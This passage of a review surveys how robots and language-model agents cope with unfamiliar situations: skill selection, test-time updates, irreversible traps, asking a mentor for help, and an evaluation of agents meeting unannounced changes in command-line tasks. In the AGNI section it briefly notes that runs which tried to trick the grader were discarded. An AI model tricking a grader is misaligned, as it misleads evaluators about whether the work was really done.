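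Three of the four test domains largely avoided this difficulty. In the kitchen, closing either the microwave or the cabinet leaves only the other one open, which the agent has seen before. In the wind, the dot's old straight path is still the best route. On the tabletop, the mug starts in an unfamiliar place, but the places near the goal are familiar. Only the cheetah had to do something that its data lacked, and it also earned reward for every bit of forward movement. QWALE's success is good evidence that its approach helps an agent return to familiar states, but weaker evidence that it helps an agent learn a skill it lacks.

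### Choosing among known behaviours

Learning a new behaviour from scratch takes thousands of steps, while switching to one the agent already has takes a single step. *Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2023) presents ROAM, a method based on this difference. The robot starts with several behaviours, each with its own policy and its own value function, which estimates how well that behaviour will do from a given state. At every time step, ROAM picks a behaviour at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(V), where V is the estimated value. A behaviour whose estimated value is 2 higher than another's is therefore about seven times as likely to be picked.

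This would work badly with ordinary value functions, which often overestimate the value of unfamiliar states. In one test, the behaviours' values averaged 779 in states they had visited and 746 in states that only the others had visited, so the estimates were little help in telling which behaviour suited the situation. Before deployment, ROAM trains each value function to be higher in its own behaviour's states and lower in the others'. After this training, the averages were 779 and 543.

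A simulated four-legged robot first learned nine ways of limping, each with a different joint frozen. It then had to walk 10 metres with one of the three remaining joints frozen at a time, switching every 100 steps. Fine-tuning a single policy took 3,797 steps on average. Choosing among the limps without updating them took 1,565, and choosing among them while also fine-tuning took 1,199. In a second test, with slippery feet, the figures were 8,089, 1,268 and 1,018. Choosing the right behaviour therefore accounted for most of the gain. ROAM also took less than half as many steps as Rapid Motor Adaptation, which estimates conditions from the last half second of walking.

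Chen and colleagues then gave a real robot dog, a Unitree Go1, five behaviours: ordinary walking and four walks that each had a joint frozen in a different leg. The robot had never pulled a load or worn roller skates. With 6.2 kg of luggage tied to a back leg, it finished in 25.7 seconds on average when it could choose among these behaviours, compared with 45.3 seconds using ordinary walking alone. It often chose the walk with a frozen joint in the loaded leg, so that the other three legs did the pulling. With roller skates on its front feet, it took 27.3 seconds when it could choose, but never finished using ordinary walking alone.

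Each average comes from only three trials. On skates, the robot also averaged one fall or readjustment per trial. If a person readjusted the robot, the trial included a small reset.

The robot on skates used old behaviours for a purpose nobody had trained them to serve. In the same way, a delivery robot that can keep pace behind a walking person might get through a revolving door by keeping pace with the wing. But the robot must already have the useful behaviour in its repertoire, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some situations may be too far from anything it can do. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) describes a more recent system that adapts on board the robot and has a similarly limited range. Its examples include a robot dog coping with a payload that recoils and a vehicle passing through a narrow gap in dense weeds, which the paper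 classes as slightly unfamiliar conditions within known families of skills.

### Remembering what has failed

ROAM chooses an approach based only on the robot's current state, so it can return to one that has just failed. Two related methods keep a record of failures.

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2024), in *Commonsense Reasoning for Legged Robot Adaptation with Vision-Language Models*, used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to choose a Go1 robot's skills based on camera images. The skills were walking forwards or backwards, turning left or right, crawling and climbing. Before each choice, the model reviewed the whole history of images and commands, judged whether the robot had made progress, planned several skills ahead, and compared the new plan with the old one.

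On one of five obstacle courses, the robot had to crawl under a couch, discover a dead end, back out, walk around the couch and climb over a cushion to find a red chew toy. It succeeded in 64% of trials across the five courses, with five trials per course and a limit of 100 seconds of movement. Its success rate was 36% without planning ahead, 20% without the history, and 12% with random skills. The advantage of the history is clear, but the advantage of planning ahead is less certain, at 28 percentage points with a margin of error of about 27.

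The model had general knowledge about couches and dead ends, which the earlier methods lacked, but it had less information about the robot's body. The camera sits on the robot's head, and the model sometimes struggled when the head had cleared an obstacle but the body was still stuck on it. Chen and colleagues assume that the six skills are enough to get through, so the novelty lies in when to use each one. They raised the success rate to 100% on two courses by giving the model several images labelled with the best command, but those images came from the course itself, so someone had to visit it first.

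In *To Err is Robotic*, Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) address when a robot should give up on an approach. They train a value function on expert demonstrations to predict how many steps remain. If the function predicts 40 steps now, it should predict 30 after ten more steps. If it predicts 38 instead, the robot is making too little progress. The robot then withdraws its arm, considers several new action sequences, and picks the one that stays furthest from the positions where it failed before. It does this without updating its parameters.

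In one simulated test, the robot had to lift a shower caddy while an invisible obstacle blocked some of the places to grip it. In tasks like this one, the method raised success rates by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and by more than 50 points on a real robot, whose tasks included opening a door. This simple, practical form of perseverance depends on the arm being able to withdraw safely and on the base policy containing a second approach that works.

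### Updating a robot's policy in the middle of a task

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models' parameters usually stay fixed during use. In *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) update them within a single episode of 160 steps, about a thousandth of the step limit in QWALE's trials.

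An episode that short doesn't contain enough experience to train a critic, and a reward at the end would come too late. A second pretrained model therefore watches the robot and estimates its progress, p, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward at each step is the change in progress:

rₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

The policy updates every eight steps to favour actions that increased p. It ignores later consequences altogether, which worked slightly better than including them.

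Liu and colleagues tested four models on 15 unfamiliar pick-and-place tasks in simulation. Success rates rose in 56 of the 60 model-task combinations and fell in none, so the effect is probably real, but it is small, with average gains of 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points for each group of tasks. In the most relevant task, where the object moves mid-episode, the widely used OpenVLA improved from 36% to 43%. With 240 trials for each figure, that difference is within the margin of error. On a real robot arm, OpenVLA also improved over nine tasks with 10 trials each. In one example, the gripper strayed from the plate while carrying a banana, the estimated progress fell, and the robot corrected its course.

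This reward has a similar weakness to QWALE's bonus. It penalises any step that looks like a retreat, which helps when a gripper has drifted off course but would discourage a robot from backing out from under a couch. The reward also depends on the progress model being accurate in the new situation. A model trained only on hinged doors may rate pushing harder against a revolving door as progress.

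Updating parameters while acting is risky because a bad update changes what the robot does next. *VANE* (Ji, Xia et al., 2026) keeps each proposed update separate from the working policy and adopts it only if later observations support it. The reported gains still depend on the task and the robot.

An agent can only reinforce useful actions that it takes. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026) found that pretrained robot policies fail at many new tasks without help, and often explore too poorly to discover a success through further learning. A single demonstration was enough to get their behavior roughly right, and practice then made them more reliable. A demonstration is easy to provide in a factory, but nobody can give one to a robot that is alone when it encounters an unfamiliar door.

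### Practising without resets

MEDAL is part of a larger body of work on reset-free learning, which aims to spare people from resetting the robot after every attempt. According to *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), earlier methods usually learn to undo what the robot has done, alternate between tasks that set each other up, or order starting points by difficulty. Leave No Trace, for instance, trains one policy to do the task and another to return to the start. More recently, the coding agents in *ENPIRE* (2026) have written reset routines as ordinary programs. In one, the robot pulls a graphics card out of its slot and carries it to a parking position, ready to practise inserting it again.

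These methods replace the person who performs the reset, but the robot still gets many attempts. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports that resets can also speed up learning. An agent sent back to the start at random moments learned a simple grid world faster, and the benefit was greater than for an agent that only searches at random. An agent with a single life gets neither this benefit nor further attempts.

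### Recovering from damage

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) introduced Intelligent Trial and Error, a method that lets a damaged robot learn to keep working within a few attempts. Before deployment, a computer builds a map that predicts how well thousands of behaviours will perform. When a part breaks, the robot uses the map to choose promising behaviours and tries them, without diagnosing the fault. In less than two minutes, it finds one that works despite the damage.

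Two minutes is far less than the hours that some of QWALE's trials would take on a real robot, even though this method uses several trials and QWALE uses one. The method is fast because it chooses among behaviours computed in advance, as ROAM does. However, Chen and colleagues point out that such methods usually assume a reset and another chance after each try, so a person often has to step in.

*Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) removed that requirement. Its method generates hundreds of behaviours in a simulation of the undamaged robot. After the damage, the robot learns which behaviours still work while it continues its task, taking nearby obstacles into account. Without human intervention, robots in the experiments recovered most of their ability to move. The approach suits walking robots because they can usually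 take another step after a poor one.

Some of the latest work has returned to using several attempts. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model to use records of its own failed attempts to compensate for changes in its hardware. *VLRLA* (2026) keeps the model's parameters fixed and gives it a growing history of actions and rewards from earlier episodes, which improved its success rate, including on challenging unfamiliar tasks. Both methods learn from failure, but the benefit comes in later episodes, after the first attempt has already failed.

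## Mistakes that cannot be undone

QWALE assumes that an agent can recover from its mistakes, as does most reinforcement learning theory in some form. Without this assumption, nobody can guarantee that trial and error will lead to good behaviour, because a mistake may leave the agent unable to try again.

A trap is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, so whether a state is a trap depends on the goal and on what the agent can do. A delivery robot wedged in a revolving door is in a trap if it works alone, but not if a receptionist can free it. If it drops its parcel down a drain, it is in a trap even though it can still drive anywhere in the building, because it can no longer make the delivery. Deadlines create traps too. If the parcel is due at noon, the robot can still deliver it on time after an hour-long detour that starts at nine o'clock, but not after one that starts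 at half past eleven.

### Surviving twenty new doors

Suppose each new type of door has a 5% chance of trapping the robot for good, given that it survived the earlier ones. The chance that it survives 20 types is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The robot has a 5% risk of getting permanently stuck at each new type, so it is more likely than not to be stuck by the fourteenth. If it could recover from these failures, it would lose one delivery in twenty on average and carry on. For a 90% chance of getting through all 20 types, the risk at each would have to be about 0.5%.

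Learning gives the robot a chance of surviving forever only if the risk falls fast enough that the risks of all the new types add up to a finite total. If the risk started at 5% and halved with each new type, the robot would have about a 90% chance of surviving forever. If the risk at the kth type were 5% divided by k, its chance of surviving would be 83% after 20 types and 69% after 1,000, and would keep falling towards zero. The robot would then be certain to end up in a trap eventually, even though each new type was less risky than the last.

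Looking only at the survivors can also make the risk seem smaller than it is. If a company sends out 1,000 robots that each run the 5% risk at every type, about 360 will get through all 20 types without a failure. By the formula for a run without failures, such a record is compatible with a risk of up to 14% at each type.

### Two identical doors

The robot reaches a corridor with two doors that look, sound and feel the same. One leads to the customer, and the other leads to a stairwell and locks behind the robot. A second building is identical except that the two doors are swapped.

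If the robot picks the left door with probability q, it succeeds with probability q in one building and 1 − q in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one building its chance of success is at most 50%. This is true of any learner, however well trained, because everything it observes before choosing is the same in both buildings. With ten such corridors in a row, there is some arrangement of the doors for which its chance of getting through all ten is less than 0.1%.

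Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In their version, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't safely ignore an untried action, which may be the only way to the high reward, but it can't safely try it either. Agents usually learn by exploring, but here trying an action to see where it leads can be the mistake that the agent can't undo.

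The argument holds only if the robot can't tell the doors apart before it commits to one. It would fail if there were a sign or a small window, or if the robot could prop the stairwell door open while it looked inside. So when a wrong choice is final, the robot must get its information some other way than by making the choice. If it can, the argument doesn't rule out success at unfamiliar doors.

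### Assumptions that exclude traps

Theorists usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, its shortfall in reward compared with the best policy. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per step goes to zero as the number of steps grows. This can hold if a robot always recovers after choosing the wrong door, but not if it gets stuck permanently, because its total regret then grows in proportion to the number of steps.

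The best-known way to exclude such losses is to assume ergodicity. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) calls an environment ergodic if a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. Research on average reward relies on related conditions, which make the long-run average independent of where the agent starts. The table lists these and other common assumptions.

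| Assumption | What it requires | What it means for a robot jammed in a door |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | Something returns the agent to a starting state after each episode | The jam ends with the episode |
| Communicating environment | For any two states, some policy leads from one to the other | Some series of moves will free the robot |
| Unichain policy | Wherever it starts, the agent ends up in the same set of recurring states | The jam can be permanent only if the policy is sure to end in it |
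| Regret measured from the agent's current position | The agent has to match the best policy from wherever it is now | The jam costs nothing further, since no policy could do better from there |

The unichain condition allows a trap that the policy always falls into eventually, but not one that the policy avoids. If the policy avoids a trap, a robot that starts outside it stays outside and a robot that starts inside stays inside, so there are two sets of recurring states and the condition fails. The excluded traps are the ones that matter, because a good policy would avoid them.

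If we measure regret from the agent's current position, the environment can contain traps, but regret does not include the loss from falling into one. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has entered Hell then counts as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

Some researchers allow irreversible mistakes but give the agent enough knowledge to avoid them. The agent may know exactly which actions are catastrophic, or start with a policy known to be safe and also get regular resets. This works for dangers that somebody has listed, but Lehman and colleagues note that safe reinforcement learning methods generally require an experimenter to anticipate how the environment can vary and specify the kind of risk to avoid. For example, if nobody thought of revolving doors, the list of forbidden actions won't include backing into the door's following wing.

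### Ergodicity and learning for ever

Some researchers have questioned whether ergodicity is compatible with continual learning. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, use two examples to prove that a continual reinforcement learning problem, as Abel and colleagues define it, can have either an ergodic or a non-ergodic environment.

In one example, the environment has a single state and two actions. One action gives the higher reward for a while, then the other does, and they keep alternating forever. The environment meets the usual ergodicity-like conditions because there is only one state to reach, yet the best agent never settles on one action. In the other example, the agent starts at random in one of two states and can never move to the other, so the environment is not ergodic. The agent still has to keep learning, because the best action in each state keeps changing.

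This is a sound reply to the claim that average-reward methods and endless learning contradict each other. But it does not show whether an endless learner would survive in a world with traps, because neither example contains a trap that the agent could avoid. The single-state world has nowhere to get stuck, and in the example with sealed states, the agent ends up in one at random before it has done anything.

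Rojas and Lee also note that their conditions need to hold only within each task, not across the whole sequence. The robot can therefore move to a new building and never return to the old one. But within the new building, the communicating condition still requires a way back from every state, including the inside of the revolving door on the first morning.

### Agents that try everything

Cohen and colleagues asked what follows from requiring an agent to eventually act as well as possible, without assuming ergodicity. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best possible value with probability 1. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. The requirement is weak in one respect, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its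 present position.

They also assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no way of acting in it yields near-maximal reward forever. They then prove that, for any event, with probability 1 it either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following some fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability.

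The event in question is the agent's destruction. Suppose the robot has driven into a lift shaft's loading hatch three times without harm and decides never to do so again. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which a fourth attempt would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment can't ignore that one. The same reasoning applies after the fourth attempt and the fifth, so the robot has to keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is 0.6%.

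A slightly weaker version of the result holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

Cohen and colleagues call the alternative to destruction incapacitation. They argue that if an advanced agent in the real world can no longer bring about its own destruction, it has lost much of its normal power to act. That is plausible for a robot locked in a cupboard, but the theorem also covers milder cases, such as the landlord bricking up the hatch, which makes destruction there inaccessible and leaves the robot no worse off. The theorem does not determine which of these will happen, or when, so it gives no failure rate for first encounters. It does show that a designer who wants the robot to survive should not also demand that it find the best policy in every possible world.

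Cohen and colleagues point out that AIXI, a famous theoretical agent, escapes the result because it may stop exploring. AIXI weighs all computable environments by their probability and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The paper illustrates how exploration can stop with a simpler agent that has two actions. The familiar action always gives a reward of ½. The other either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, and the agent starts by considering these two possibilities equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unknown action once at the outset is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it then sees only about a 1% chance that the action will ever give a reward. Another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries it again.

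This agent may miss a reward twice as large as the one it settles for. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

### Asking a mentor

If trying unfamiliar actions is too dangerous and never trying them wastes opportunities, an agent can ask someone who knows more. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or lets the mentor act. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's action.

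The guarantee for Mentee has four conditions. The true environment must be computable, the mentor's policy must be among those Mentee considers possible, Mentee's initial beliefs must have finite entropy, and rewards beyond some fixed horizon must count for very little. Finite entropy means that Mentee has only a limited amount to learn. If all four conditions hold, then with probability 1, the chance that Mentee defers goes to zero, and its expected future reward ends up at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

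The gap described earlier remains because the Mentee is compared with a mentor "from the same position". If the Mentee is in a trap, it does as well as a mentor would in that trap. Cohen and colleagues say that only the Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation could still lead the Mentee to destruction when it acts on its own beliefs.

An approximate version of Mentee ran in a ten-by-ten grid, where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than the mentor, which did not seek rewards.

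In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the agent's payoff at each step as its chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is its chance of surviving the whole run, as in the calculation with twenty doors. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from what the mentor would do.

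They assume what they call local generalisation, which means that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If x and x′ are two situations, using the advice for x′ in x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. Even so, their first theorem is discouraging. If the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps as runs get longer, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1. The mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

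A calculation shows how this can happen. Let situations be points on a line divided into 10,000 short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict it in another. With L = 1, a wrong action has on average a 1-in-40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks for advice 1,000 times in a million steps has none for at least 9,000 of the sections, and guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Although no single mistake is very dangerous, the agent's chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 77,000.

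The way out is to limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The main guarantee covers a choice between two actions, though Plaut, Zhu and Russell extend it to more. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. In addition, one of two conditions must hold. Either the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the situations do not cluster too tightly. Both dimensions, written d, measure how many different patterns of answers the class can produce. The degree of clustering is σ: no set of situations may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If each situation is described by n numbers and the run lasts T steps, the expected regret is at most a constant times

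(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

This goes to zero as T grows. The number of questions grows more slowly than T, provided that the situations stay within a limited range. (If only the Littlestone condition holds, σ drops out.)

The agent follows a standard learning algorithm that mostly predicts what the mentor would do. Before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none close enough, it asks the mentor. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the check limits the harm each one does. Making the check stricter for longer planned runs allows the total risk to fall, not just the average.

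That paper left open whether an agent with one attempt and irreversible actions could also earn a high reward, not just survive, while asking its mentor for help less and less often. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved in 2025 that it could, again assuming local generalisation and the usual limits on the class of policies. Regret here is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, following its own path, minus the agent's total, so the reward lost to an early jam counts in full. Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T.

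The bound on regret grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where T is the length of the run and n is how many numbers describe each situation. Cutting the bound on average regret per step to a tenth therefore takes a run 10^(2n+2) times as long. That factor is 10,000 when n is one and ten billion when n is four. A camera image contains far more than four numbers, so the factor would be much larger. This is an upper bound, though, and an agent might do much better in practice.

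A delivery robot with a person on the radio could use the same principle without the mathematics. It would ask for help at the revolving door, and the person would tell it to wait for a gap and walk round with the wing. However, the person would be mostly responsible for that first success. The theory shows that the robot will need to ask less often later if new situations become rare, not that it could have managed alone. In the 2024 result, the bound on the number of questions rises with the spread of situations the agent has met, so the robot may have to keep asking if it keeps meeting things far outside its experience.

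The mentor has to be available before the agent's next step and has to be right. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if a high-stakes use has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that use.

### The unfamiliar mushroom

An agent with nobody to ask can still choose not to act. For example, a forager might find a mushroom of a kind she has never seen. Its brown cap, pale gills and pleasant smell match those of several kinds she eats every autumn. Most of what she can observe suggests it is edible, and she might reasonably put the probability at 99%.

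She should still leave it. If a good meal is worth 1 and dying is worth −10,000, the expected value of eating the mushroom is 0.99 − 100, or about −99. She would have to be more than 99.99% sure for eating it to make sense, and resemblance can't make her that sure.

The shared features are a poor guide because they may not determine whether the mushroom is poisonous. Local generalisation has the same weakness. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a description that recorded only size, as a single number, would make two very different cases look alike. They reply that a better description would set the cases far apart, and that the agent needs only a measure of distance, not the description itself. That is true, but someone still has to supply the right distances. The forager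 would already need to know, for example, that a ring on the stem matters more than the colour of the cap.

Holding back is easy for her because she knows what will happen if she does. She will walk home and eat something else.

### When waiting is the mistake

Now suppose that the forager has been lost for weeks and is starving, with no other food and no prospect of rescue. She knows no more about the mushroom than before. But if waiting means almost certain death, eating it is the better choice even at a 30% risk of poison. Caution is wise only if she knows that waiting is less dangerous than eating.

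Robots face the same comparison. Stopping when something strange happens is sensible in an empty corridor, but it may be the worst thing a robot can do on a tram line. A drone can't simply switch off its motors, and a walking robot can't always freeze mid-step. Kumar and colleagues' overloaded robot rarely fell, but it was on ground where standing still was safe.

A novelty can also break the assumptions that make a fallback action safe. Suppose the robot's fallback is to back away from any door that behaves oddly. This works with a hinged door, because the space behind the robot stays empty. A revolving door makes pushing forward a bad plan, but it also makes backing away dangerous, because the next wing is coming up from behind. The robot may not have learned either fact.

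A designer can reduce this problem by making the agent prefer actions that it can undo. One approach to safe exploration that Cohen and colleagues list is to take only actions that will probably allow a return to the current state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a related method that learns from the order of events. If one state comes before another but never after it, the agent probably can't get back from the second to the first. But this method needs many earlier sequences to learn from, and the robot has none that involve a revolving door.

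The robot can still try a small action first. From outside the door, it could push the glass a few centimetres, see which way the glass moves, and check that it can still roll backwards. This takes a few seconds and may reveal that the door turns. But some dangers can't be tested safely with a small action. Half a step over an edge can be as bad as a full step, and with the two identical doors, the lock closes as soon as the robot goes through.

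### Noticing that something is new

A robot needs some trigger for holding back or asking for help. One option is to compare the present situation with earlier ones. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues do this by checking whether the mentor has approved the same action in a similar situation. At a strange door, the robot may therefore have enough precedent to stop but not to push. The great advantage of this check is that it happens before the robot acts.

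A detector based on unfamiliar appearance can misjudge danger. In *NovPhy*, it would raise a false alarm for a new colour of pig, which hardly changed the task, and miss magnetic wood, which could look the same as ordinary wood but ruin a good shot.

Another option is a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The designers record how large its prediction errors usually are under familiar conditions, then set a threshold above which an error counts as a sign of novelty. At the revolving door, the world model predicts that the glass will swing away like a hinged door. Instead, the glass slides sideways and a second wing appears, so the error jumps. This method can detect a door that looks ordinary but behaves strangely, but the robot gets the warning only after it pushes, which is too late if the first push traps it.

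False alarms are a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the designers set the threshold so that only one normal step in 1,000 exceeds it. A delivery takes 250 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an ordinary delivery is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

If one delivery in 1,000 contains a real novelty and the detector never misses it, only about one in 220 deliveries that set off an alarm will contain something new, and the person on the radio would soon stop listening. Raising the threshold until only 1% of ordinary deliveries set off an alarm improves this to about one in eleven, but a higher threshold also misses more of the subtler changes. Waiting for several large errors in a row filters out passing glitches, such as a reflection on the glass, but delays the warning. A similar delay kept NAPPING from adapting on the first attempt in most of its tests.

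Even a perfect alarm would show the robot only that something is wrong. A large prediction error is equally consistent with a door that turns, one that slides and one that has broken. The direction of the error can help. If the model predicted that the glass would move forward and it moved left instead, that suggests a different kind of motion. But the robot can use this clue only if it has some idea of what else a door might do.

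The alarm's value depends on where the robot is when the alarm goes off. Outside the revolving door, with the parcel dry and the pavement clear, the robot can stop and call the depot, losing only time. Between two of the door's moving wings, it has a second or two to decide whether to go on, stop or back out, and the alarm doesn't help it choose.

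## How language-model agents handle an unannounced change

A large language model's training data probably includes descriptions of revolving doors, so the model may be able to work out why a door is behaving oddly. Researchers have tested this kind of ability in software by having a language-model agent work through a computer's command line and changing something about the computer without telling the agent.

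### Adapting through the transcript

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program called a harness, which runs the commands the model writes and adds the results to a transcript. The model reads the transcript before writing each command, so an error message at step five can lead to a different command at step six, even though the model's weights stay fixed during the task. Researchers call this in-context adaptation.

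Like the hidden state in RL², the transcript carries information from earlier steps that the agent can use to adapt. The RL² network was trained on a thousand mazes, whereas a language model's training text includes manuals, error messages and accounts of how people fixed their computers. If the language model's first approach to a problem fails, its second may come from that text.

Each run starts with an empty transcript, so an experimenter can repeatedly observe the same model's first encounter with the same change. In-context adaptation fails if evidence of the change never enters the transcript or drops out of it. It can also fail when the evidence is in the transcript but the model continues as before.

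### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Singh and colleagues built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) to produce pairs of tasks that differ by one unannounced change. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, performs each step with a different prompt.

It first attempts an ordinary task eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, it compares the attempts and lists the assumptions they relied on, such as a writable directory, an installed program or a text format. It then proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false. A change can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do, or how the computer responds to commands. GPT-5.5 edits the computer's setup to make the change and writes a new solution that should work there. The instructions and the pass criteria stay the same, and no file mentions the change.

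AGNI keeps the changed task only if the new solution passes and the original reference solution fails. GPT-5.5 then makes eight fresh attempts without being told about the change, and at least one must succeed to show that the task is solvable. GPT-5.5 then reads these attempts and discards the task if a successful one did not respond to the change or if any tried to trick the grader.

In one task, the agent has to count the lines in log files that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The usual method is to search the files with the program grep. AGNI stored the same logs in a different text encoding, UTF-16, which puts an extra byte between the letters, so the search returns zero. In one run, the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspect, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and counted correctly. In another run, GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspect, but it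 repeated the search and concluded that the words weren't there.

### How much the changes cost

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of tasks from three collections, with five runs per task and at most 32 turns per run. On Endless Terminals, the models passed 84.1% of the familiar tasks on average and 53.4% of the changed ones. The figures were 63.6% and 37.6% for TB-Lite, and 56.2% and 39.8% for Terminal-Bench 2.

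These figures don't estimate how often an ordinary software update would make an agent fail. AGNI discards changes that leave the old solution working and changes that GPT-5.5 never overcame. Singh and colleagues then sampled the remaining pairs to cover a range of difficulty. A different mix would have produced a different average, so the comparison between models is more informative than the size of the drop.

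The table covers the 140 pairs from Endless Terminals. The last two columns show how many runs on the changed tasks repeated a failed approach at least once, and how often one repetition was immediately followed by another.

| Model | Success on familiar tasks | Success on changed tasks | Runs with a repeated failure | Chance of repeating again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% | 6% |
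| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% | 50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 40% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% | 35% |

GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.8 percentage points higher than Kimi-2.6 on the familiar tasks and 12.8 points lower on the changed ones. The lead could easily be luck, but the deficit probably isn't, since the margin of error is about 11 points even counting the five runs at a task as a single result. So two models that are practically tied under familiar conditions can differ a lot when they first encounter a change. The order of GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reverses between the familiar and changed tasks, but both differences are within the margin of error.

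The models did not all run with the same settings. For example, GPT-5.4-mini used high reasoning effort, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash used none and still passed 74.2% of the changed tasks.

Because the adaptation gap is measured in percentage points, it can also understate how much a weak model is affected. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 fell from 21.1% to 6.9% and GPT-5.4-mini from 75.9% to 46.6%. Mistral's gap is about half as large, but it lost two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost less than two-fifths.

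### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

To find out how much of the loss came from not knowing what had changed, Singh and colleagues added a short note to the instructions that described what was unusual about the computer but not how to deal with it. For the delivery robot, a similar note would say that the entrance has a revolving door. The note recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the task, but more than a quarter remained even when the model knew about the change from the start.

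Discovering a change takes several steps, and agents can fail at different ones. GPT-5.5 read the runs on the changed Endless Terminals tasks and judged how far the agent got in each. An agent counted as having recognised the change if it treated the evidence as unexpected, as having diagnosed it if it identified the cause well enough to respond, and as having revised its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle.

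| Share of runs that | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was wrong | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models noticed trouble about equally often. When GPT-5.5 noticed it, it nearly always found the cause and a way past it. Grok-4.20's rate of diagnosing the cause was about 25 points lower than its rate of noticing trouble, and its rate of revising its method was another 8 points lower. Revising counts only new methods that worked, so some of those 8 points may come from runs that tried a new method and failed. GPT-5.5 also judged both its own runs and its competitors', with access to what the change was and whether each run had passed.

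For every model, a revision that followed a diagnosis succeeded more often than one that didn't. The rates were 64% with a diagnosis and 20% without for Grok-4.20, and 86% and 70% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This may be partly because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

### Retrying

Repeating a failed approach once can be sensible, as it was with the key and the locked chest. Kimi-2.6 repeated a failed approach in slightly more runs than GPT-5.4-mini, but it nearly always stopped after one repetition, whereas GPT-5.4-mini repeated the approach again half the time. After one repetition, the three models that passed about 74% of the changed tasks repeated the approach again at most 10% of the time, while the other four did so at least 35% of the time.

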